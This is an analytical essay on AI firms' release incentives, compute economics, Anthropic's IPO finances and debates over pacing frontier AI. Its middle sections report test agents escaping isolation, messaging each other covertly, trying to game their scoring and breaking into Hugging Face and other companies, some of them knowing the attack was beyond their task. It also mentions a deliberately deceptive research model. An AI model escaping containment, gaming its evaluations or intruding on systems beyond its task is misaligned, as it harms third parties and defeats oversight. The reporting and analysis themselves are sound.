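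OpenAI did not give its total revenue alongside this figure, but advertising is clearly a small part of it. IT之家 reported that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users by September. If they paid an average of only $5 a month, subscriptions would bring in $6 billion a year, six times the advertising run rate.

OpenAI aims to earn $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* (2026). The run rate was only $100 million in March. EMARKETER analyst Nate Elliot expects OpenAI to miss the 2026 target "by a country mile". If sales grew at a steady rate from March to August, OpenAI had earned only about $200 million by the end of August and would need about $570 million a month for the rest of the year, nearly seven times its August pace. EMARKETER also expects American companies to spend only $5.41 billion on chatbot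 advertising in 2030.

A company so far from its targets will feel pressure to show more advertisements or encourage more use, as Hitzig feared. OpenAI's decision to lift limits on free text chats fits that concern, since a company that loses money on every free answer would normally keep them. But answers may have become cheap enough to offer without limits, or OpenAI may have accepted a loss to gain users. OpenAI's records of advertising revenue and cost per free conversation would show which explanation is right.

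### How computing costs ended Sora

OpenAI's video app Sora is the best example of computing costs cutting short a product built for growth. It reportedly cost $1 million a day. Estimates of its audience range from 500,000 to 4.7 million users, so the monthly cost per user was between about $6.40 and $60. The cost and user estimates may not refer to the same weeks, but even $6.40 is about 75 times what Facebook spent per user in 2011.

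Sora was costly to run and had already lost much of its audience. Threads had also lost much of its audience, but Meta kept it open. A social network of text and photographs is fairly cheap to run for a small audience, whereas OpenAI had to give Sora scarce chips that it could have used for products with paying customers.

Computing costs limited the growth race in Sora's case by shortening the product's life to about seven months. Facebook might have kept a similar product running for years in the hope that the network effect would return. The shorter life also limited how long Sora could do harm, though OpenAI had not intended the costs as a safeguard. The costs did not make OpenAI more careful at the start, since the company restricted fake celebrity videos only after the launch.

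### New models and revenue

A developer can be in a hurry to sell better models even if it has little interest in how long people chat. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its last quarter. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, citing Reuters, reports that in its draft prospectus the company treated continuous, overlapping releases as part of its business, because new models drive customers' use and therefore revenue.

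The 80% figure makes releases look more valuable than they are. When a new model replaces an old one, most customers switch to it, and their spending counts as revenue from the new model. Many of them would have kept paying for the old one if Anthropic had delayed the launch. By delaying, Anthropic would lose the growth the new model would have brought, plus any customers who left for a rival in the meantime.

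In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, after growing almost 150% in the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with others. He notes that people disliked several versions of Opus and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter.

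A lack of chips may instead have limited Anthropic's sales. But even if the quality of its models was the main reason, its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter. If all of that growth had depended on new models, a three-month delay would have cost the company that amount in sales, or about 4% of its cash and short-term investments at the end of September. That loss would have been large, but Anthropic could have survived it.

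Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion, and many of its biggest customers have no long contract. They could leave quickly if Claude leaked their data, which gives Anthropic a good reason to be careful, but they could also leave quickly for a more capable model. Because no network effect holds them, Anthropic has to keep its models competitive, so weak lock-in may intensify the release race.

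### Contracts that outlast a delay

Anthropic has to reserve much of its computing power years before it knows how much customers will want. In its amended filing of November 2, it reported about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Earlier tallies were lower because they covered fewer agreements. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic couldn't cancel about 70% of that amount.

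Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, unless the supplier seriously breaches the contract. But Anthropic can leave its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027. The total therefore overstates what Anthropic would have to pay if demand collapsed, though most of it would be hard to avoid.

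Anthropic has about $69.8 billion in payments due in the 12 months after September 2026. At its third-quarter rate, its annual revenue would be $67.8 billion, slightly less than these payments alone. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) puts the total due before December 2030 at $447.5 billion, so payments after the first year would average nearly $120 billion annually. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's yearly revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars for this spending to pay off.

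The three cases change when a company has already paid for chips that would otherwise stand idle, because another answer then costs it almost nothing. The heavy subscriber now earns the company $20, the same as the light one. Even the cheaper advertisements become profitable, earning $24 a month from the heavy user and 80 cents from the light one. A chatbot company then has much the same reason as Facebook to want people to use its product more.

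The opposite happens when chips are scarce. If another customer would pay 3 cents for the same answer, a heavy subscriber's 3,000 answers cost the company $90 in lost sales. This is closer to Anthropic's position in 2026. It told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", and in the third quarter it secured $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. Its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million, largely because of that spending. A $2 billion non-cash charge for its donation-matching program also contributed.

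A shortage of computing capacity should also make it less costly to delay a model. A company that already sells everything its chips can produce has little capacity for new customers, so a new model would partly replace sales of the old one. The company may still want to release it to raise prices, serve people more cheaply or keep them from switching to a competitor. The pressure to release would be greater if new chips arrived without enough customers to use them. Tom's Hardware expects Anthropic to be paying for most of its large computing deals during 2027. If demand then falls short, the company will have to pay for idle computers while it waits for safety tests.

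Idle computers could also help safety. Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool for research, training and customers, so a long test takes capacity from paying work when chips are scarce, but uses only power and staff time when they are idle. OpenAI's new monitoring would likewise be cheaper to run with spare capacity. But spare capacity also raises the cost of waiting for test results, which is likely to matter more than the lower direct cost of testing for a company with large fixed payments.

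### Cheaper answers

The cost of computing also protects users less as answers get cheaper. Yeni Şafak, citing Morningstar data, reported that prices for processing text fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026. If the cost of an answer fell by the same proportion, the heavy user in the example would cost 90 cents a month instead of $30. A $20 subscription would then make a profit of $19.10, and advertisements at 4 cents each would earn $23.10 after costs.

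Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, because a developer may cut prices to win customers. Prices for the most capable models have also fallen more slowly. Anthropic cut its Opus prices by only 20% in September, and agents use more tokens for each task, which offsets part of the saving. But simple conversation, the use that matters most for emotional dependence, needs far less computing than a long programming job. If computing costs discourage developers from keeping lonely people talking, that effect will probably weaken each year.

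### Whether Anthropic could afford to wait

Anthropic's current wealth gives it more freedom than one would expect from its contracts. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It then sold shares in November, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts its own proceeds at about $79.4 billion. A separate sale to business partners raised another $26 billion. Together these sums would cover more than three years of payments at the first-year rate, without counting customer revenue.

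On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe. He said the company would not yield to business pressure and that the new money strengthened its resolve. The cash makes this promise more believable in the near term, since Anthropic would not go bankrupt if it held back a model for several months.

Anthropic's structure also protects its leaders from impatient shareholders. Its seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so new investors can't force a launch by voting. But Zuckerberg had majority control too, and it let his own priorities prevail without making Facebook cautious.

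Those priorities may include staying ahead regardless of finances. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. In his reading, Anthropic is also unwilling to slow development unilaterally. A company that believes it could lose in this way would have reason to hurry even if it had enough cash to wait.

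## Harms that can be fixed after release and harms that cannot

Shipping a product first and fixing it later is defensible when the company will notice any harm soon, the harm will stay limited until then, and someone can undo it. A misplaced button on a website meets all three conditions, but a leak of medical records fails the last one because nobody can make strangers forget what they have read.

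Repairing a product stops it from hurting more people, but does not undo the harm to those it has already hurt. A company can therefore fix a fault very quickly and still leave permanent damage.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a company can release a chatbot now or test it for three more months. The delay would cost $50 million, counting both the company's losses and the benefits its users would miss. All the figures for this company are invented.

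The chatbot has a fault that makes it give 10,000 people a month bad advice about their bills, costing each of them $100. More testing would find the fault. If the company releases the chatbot now, notices the problem within a month and takes another month to fix it, the harm comes to $2 million, which is much less than the cost of waiting.

That answer changes if any of the three conditions fails. A fault left unrepaired for more than 50 months would cost more than the delay. If the chatbot had 30 times as many users, two months of bad advice would cost $60 million. If the advice concerned medicines and killed one in every 2,000 people who received it, ten people would die in two months. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at $10 million or more, so the harm would be at least $100 million, and compensation could not reverse the deaths.

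Now suppose the chatbot has no common fault but carries a small chance of a disaster. The delay is worthwhile if

*r* × *L* > *D*,

where *r* is how much the delay reduces the probability of the disaster, *L* is the loss the disaster would cause and *D* is the cost of the delay. If three months of testing would halve the probability, the delay saves these amounts on average:

| Chance of disaster without the delay | $10 billion loss | $100 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
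|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.5 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| 1 in 100 | $50 million | $500 million | $5 billion |

If the possible loss is $100 billion, the expected saving from waiting equals the cost of the delay when the chance of that loss is 1 in 1,000. The company should therefore wait if the chance is 1 in 100 and release now if it is 1 in 10,000. Two people who disagree only about this small probability can reach opposite conclusions.

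Experience is unlikely to settle their disagreement. The bad advice about bills would affect 10,000 people in the first month, but a company that released 20 models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, would have a 98% chance of never having one. Its clean record would be weak evidence of whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or zero. OpenAI's argument that it learns from frequent releases is therefore much stronger for common faults than for rare disasters.

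A large risk doesn't always justify a delay, because *r* measures only the part of the risk that waiting removes. If the tests can't detect the danger, or a rival will launch anyway, as Tan assumes, waiting may not reduce the risk at all. If the company would bear only a tenth of a $100 billion loss, a delay that saves society $500 million saves the company only $50 million.

### Permanent harms from platforms and repairable ones from AI

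Some harms linked to social media were permanent. The reviewers Facebook hired in 2017 could remove violent videos sooner, but they could not undo the killings already shown on the site.

Military officers and others in Myanmar used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, before and during a 2017 army campaign that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators later called Facebook's response slow and ineffective. Facebook banned the army's commander in August 2018, a year after the campaign began, and acknowledged that November that it had not done enough to stop people from using the site to incite violence. The army had persecuted the Rohingya long before Facebook arrived, so nobody can say how much of the violence would have happened without it. Facebook's later improvements could not undo whatever harm it had contributed to.

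Many AI faults, by contrast, are unusually easy to repair. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can change it for everyone at once. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but this did not undo the consequences for anyone who had quit a job on the chatbot's encouragement.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned during training, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's help. The developer can't correct those copies or see how people use them, and users can often remove the safeguards with further training. Because a developer can delay publication but can't reverse it, the same suspected danger justifies more testing before publishing weights than before opening access to a hosted model.

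Publishing weights also has benefits that are hard to get any other way. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to analyze the attack with leading hosted models, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on the company's own computers, which kept stolen credentials inside the company. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

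### The July break-in

A model can do harm before its developer has decided whether to release it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause of the July incident was a research model that the company did not intend to release.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It gave them fewer safeguards than its public products and relied on isolating them. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may have been impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks got around the isolation, began working together and looked for ways to cheat, which led them into other companies' systems.

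Three investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on a company. They seemed to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not included that check.

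Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to describing this as AI acting on its own. In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, he said that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that the system had followed its instructions. OpenAI's account supports him on the safeguards. The company had not applied its monitoring to these tests, and it calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But no one had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. In their written reasoning before acting, some agents noted that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

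OpenAI's review let the investigators examine only part of what happened, leaving out the earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

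Much of the known damage was repairable. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and saw no sign that they had tampered with public models. Its staff closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. However, the agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset, and nobody can be sure of retrieving every copy of data that has been public. The harm also stayed limited partly because the agents were looking for information about a test. If they had altered the public models, which many people download, the harm could have spread much further.

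OpenAI did much worse at noticing the problem. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, security staff rebuilt the affected system, but the people leading that response did not know about the messages. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI does not mention a rival as a reason for restarting the tests, so the case is better evidence of poor control than of racing.

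### Other intrusions during tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which meant reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic found that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. The earliest case dated from April, but Anthropic did not identify it until late July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed. Anthropic later found a fourth case, according to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

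Meta and Google had similar incidents. KTVU reports that Meta's Muse model hacked another company after a test setup mistake left it with internet access. In September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

These intrusions happened during tests, so longer testing could cause more of them if developers give capable models weak isolation and few safeguards. The company in the earlier example would have to weigh the risks of the three extra months of testing against the benefits.

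Developers can reduce that danger by protecting their tests as strongly as their products. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the same kind of test, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI designed this measurement with the July attack in mind, so these protections might work less well against other kinds of misbehavior.

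### Whether to act before there is proof

OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in, which it called a "warning shot". One of the three investigators used the same phrase in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and warned that it might be the last one. People who take this view want developers to act on near misses, because stronger evidence might not come until a disaster happens.

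Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Without recommending a policy, they describe a compromise that several developers adopted in 2025. When tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, the companies released the models with additional safeguards. This is less burdensome than a long delay, but it depends on the safeguards being effective.

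Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks talk of threats to humanity's survival draws attention away from dangers that already exist. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), she gave the example of military technology, where AI systems "are already used to kill people". Those deaths are as irreversible as any future catastrophe, so her objection is about which dangers should take priority, not whether permanent harm deserves special care.

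There is some evidence that attention has shifted. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced AI. They say it complements work on broader concerns, including work by a United Nations panel, so other experts may still be giving the omitted subjects proper attention.

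Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, has the opposite priorities. He fears that AI could make biological weapons or nuclear war more likely. But he also distrusts the companies' warnings, and told the Associated Press that they were a way to "dissipate and redirect" political will. He and Shoker could agree that companies' warnings are no substitute for action and still disagree about which danger to address first.

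Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that many catastrophic scenarios misjudge how technology spreads. They compare AI to electricity and say that researchers may invent new methods quickly, but organizations can take decades to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If so, people will usually see harms on a small scale first and have time to respond. They also worry that drastic measures against speculative risks, such as limiting powerful AI to a few companies, would concentrate power. They prefer to make society more resilient to many kinds of harm.

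The break-in at Hugging Face is partly evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Slow adoption offered no protection, because the agents did damage from inside their developer's testing environment. But the remedies were fairly ordinary, including better isolation, closer monitoring and clearer rules about who can stop a test. The damage was also small enough for companies to learn from it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

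### What the experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers over several rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe within five years. They first assumed that companies and governments would take no additional precautions, then that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts. These are the five risks they rated most severe without further precautions:

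| Risk | No additional precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

The experts thought practical precautions could more than halve the danger from "competitive dynamics", which include the release race. They judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. This fits the premise that the harm falls on outsiders, and one participant saw "a direct analogy to social media".

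The percentages are hard to use in an expected-cost calculation because the definition of a catastrophe was so broad. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Reducing the chance of a $100 billion loss by ten percentage points is worth $10 billion on average, less than twice the $5.4 billion in sales that a three-month delay might cost Anthropic alone. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, so the same reduction in the chance of that loss is worth $1 trillion.

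Saeri and colleagues caution that the estimates reflect beliefs, not measured frequencies. The experts rated only the risks they knew most about, and specialists may be unusually worried about their own field. The categories also overlap, so adding the percentages would count some disasters twice. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

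The survey gives limited support to the idea that concern about catastrophes crowds out other concerns. When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, but disinformation and influence came third with 22.1%, just ahead of dangerous capabilities. The same group evidently worried about both established and more speculative harms. The survey does not show whether governments can attend to both with limited staff and money, but their budgets could help answer that question.

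Precautions also differ in how easily people can reverse them. If a fear proves groundless, a developer can end a three-month delay and release its model. A law that limits advanced AI to a few companies may be much harder to repeal, because those companies would have the money and political influence to defend it. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short delay or closer monitoring more easily than a permanent restriction.

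## Competing while warning of catastrophe

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all warned that AI could do irreversible harm on an enormous scale, yet they still compete to build it. Social media executives never gave comparable warnings about their own products. This difference changes the accusation that companies ship first and fix later, because a company that predicts a disaster can't claim afterwards that nobody foresaw it.

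### Three years of warnings

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Musk had already signed an open letter that year calling for a pause in AI development, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* recalls, and he announced xAI in July. Altman and Amodei later became more specific:

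- In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.
- In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay on what he called the "real danger" of civilization-level damage, Axios reported. Quartz adds that he described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap".
- On June 4, 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Within a week Amodei was arguing that government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports.
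- Also in June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that a global body should ultimately be able to help slow AI down. In July Altman said he had discussed the "need" to do so with White House officials.

Both companies were preparing to sell shares at the time. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that Anthropic filed confidential paperwork three days before its June post, and that OpenAI announced its own filing on the day Altman and Pachocki published their post.

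Facebook's leaders mostly denied or played down harm. Two days after the 2016 American election, Zuckerberg called it "a pretty crazy idea" that false stories on Facebook had influenced the vote, a remark he later said he regretted. When Haugen's documents came out in 2021, he wrote that it was "just not true" that the company put profit above safety. According to Digi24's *Șeful Anthropic compară riscurile AI cu cele ale industriei tutunului*, Amodei said in November 2025 that AI companies could end up like tobacco and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and didn't talk about them.

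AI executives have been more open about future catastrophes than about harm their own products may already have done. Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins only after a newspaper asked, and OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. It is easier to warn about a danger the whole industry might create than to admit harm for which the company could be held liable.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

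In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which he said had made progress drastically faster since about that summer. The second was that, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

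His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuous access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This would need government support, because competition law might forbid some of these agreements.
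3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The outside evaluators were the only measure Anthropic committed to unilaterally. They can tell the public whether a company is being careful, but they don't slow development. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and that progress "will still seem fast". In November a group claimed that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Even if true, this would not contradict the essay, since a company can double its speed and still go slower than it could have. A promise to "pace" development is therefore very hard to enforce unless it includes a number.

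Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. The next day he said companies could start without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer for his data centers. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that details remained to be worked out, and he linked it to DeepMind's own proposal for an industry standards body.

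Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's point that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially on terms set by the company he thought was winning. Amodei has expressed similar unease, saying in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* (2025) that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. On November 30 he published a second essay proposing that Congress write pacing into law. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

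### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them in its filing, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards, and that its models might improve faster than the company could evaluate and protect them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also quotes warnings that models could "resist shutdown" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

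Companies selling shares routinely list everything that could go wrong, partly because investors can sue over risks that a company hid. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. The passages most relevant to the comparison with Facebook are less dramatic. *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, in The New Republic, reports Anthropic's acknowledgment that regular use may affect mental health and cognitive development in ways that "are not yet fully understood". Anthropic also admits that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model, which is close to describing a practice of shipping first and fixing later.

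David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk", because investors were paying to make AI more autonomous when safety might not keep up. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic also told investors its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Investors therefore knew when they bought the shares that the technology was dangerous and that reducing the danger could slow Anthropic down.

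### The argument for competing carefully

Amodei has called Anthropic's approach a "middle way" between leaving AI to others and building it recklessly. The reasoning behind it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
2. The result will be safer if a careful developer is among the leaders.
3. A developer can influence research, rivals and lawmakers only if its models are competitive.
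4. Careful people should therefore compete.

Critics answer that Anthropic's founders helped make the claim about inevitability true. Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of the model behind ChatGPT. Google had a comparable chatbot but kept it from the public until ChatGPT pushed it to compete. Whatever was true in 2020, one company's departure would probably change little now, because the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average, according to Epoch AI figures in TechCentral.ie.

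But even if someone will eventually build a technology, they won't necessarily build it as soon. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If so, bringing powerful AI forward by a year could have greatly increased it. He could reply that an extra year was worth less in 2023. In his view, a pause made little sense then because studying those models to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That answers the complaint about lost research time, but governments could have used an extra year at any stage to prepare.

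Whether a careful developer makes the race safer by joining it depends on how its rivals react. Suppose a careful developer would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it won, and a careless one 20%. If only careless developers compete, the chance of disaster is 20%. If a careful one joins and wins half the time, the average falls to 15%. But another strong competitor may also make everyone hurry. If that raises both risks by half, to 15% and 30%, the average becomes 22.5%, which is worse than if the careful developer had stayed out. With these invented numbers, joining helps only if it raises the risks by less than a third.

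Anthropic has clearly had both effects on OpenAI. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI tried the problem after seeing online rumors that Anthropic had already solved it. The same month, Altman copied Amodei's promise on evaluators within a day. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Amodei argues in his second essay that the risks depend heavily on how people build AI, including how carefully they train a model and whether they are willing to hold it back. Care surely matters, but a rival's haste can reduce how careful a company thinks it can be. thezvi also complains that Amodei asserts more than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

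Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 example of research that needed a competitive model. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was planning a version of Claude that would secretly try to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing simply helpful. He wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception, which he couldn't have tested on a model too weak to deceive anyone.

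Outsiders have since shown that they can do important work without building frontier models. METR examined the Hugging Face attack, and the evaluation group Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites, the Associated Press reported. Researchers can also now download models only a few months behind the leaders. But METR needed OpenAI's permission to see its records, and Altman might not have matched a promise made by a small laboratory with no customers. The case for building frontier models is therefore stronger for influencing rivals than for doing research. But staying competitive enough to have that influence involves using AI to build better AI, the development that worries Amodei most.

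Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs limits, or it would justify almost anything. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, says a company is racing when it does something harmful because it believes the world will be better off if it wins. To tell a justified race from self-delusion, he proposes that the company write down in advance when it would stop, check that its rivals really are close, compare the harm of losing with the harm of racing, seriously try alternatives, and involve people who have no money or power at stake.

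Anthropic does well on trying alternatives, since Amodei has proposed several. It does worse on stopping conditions, because in February 2026 it removed its pledge to pause. Its record on disinterested decision-makers is mixed. The members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust qualify, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule them.

### Protests by employees

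By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow frontier development deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter. A letter to the government that management helped write is a weak form of protest, though the number of signatures shows that the concern was widespread.

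Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on September 8 that he was leaving. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival.

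Coxon and Hubinger faced a smaller version of the choice Anthropic's founders made. A worried employee can stay and try to make the work safer, or leave to avoid contributing to it. Saunders suggests leaving as the default for anyone who is kept away from important information, sees bad decisions go uncorrected or no longer trusts the people in charge. He resigned from OpenAI after reaching that point. While still at the company, he and several colleagues had persuaded it to promise not to release its most dangerous systems unless it first reduced the risk.

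Saunders says that OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of vested shares worth millions of dollars if they criticized the company, and that it rolled these terms back only under pressure. Hubinger and Thomas, by contrast, made their remarks under their own names while still employed. The objections of Facebook's integrity staff became public only through leaks.

### Why some people reject a slowdown

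In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most common reason for not pausing. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". American officials fear that China would then become the world's main supplier of AI and gain diplomatic and military power from it. President Trump said those raising the alarm were describing "things that won't happen", and called talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China.

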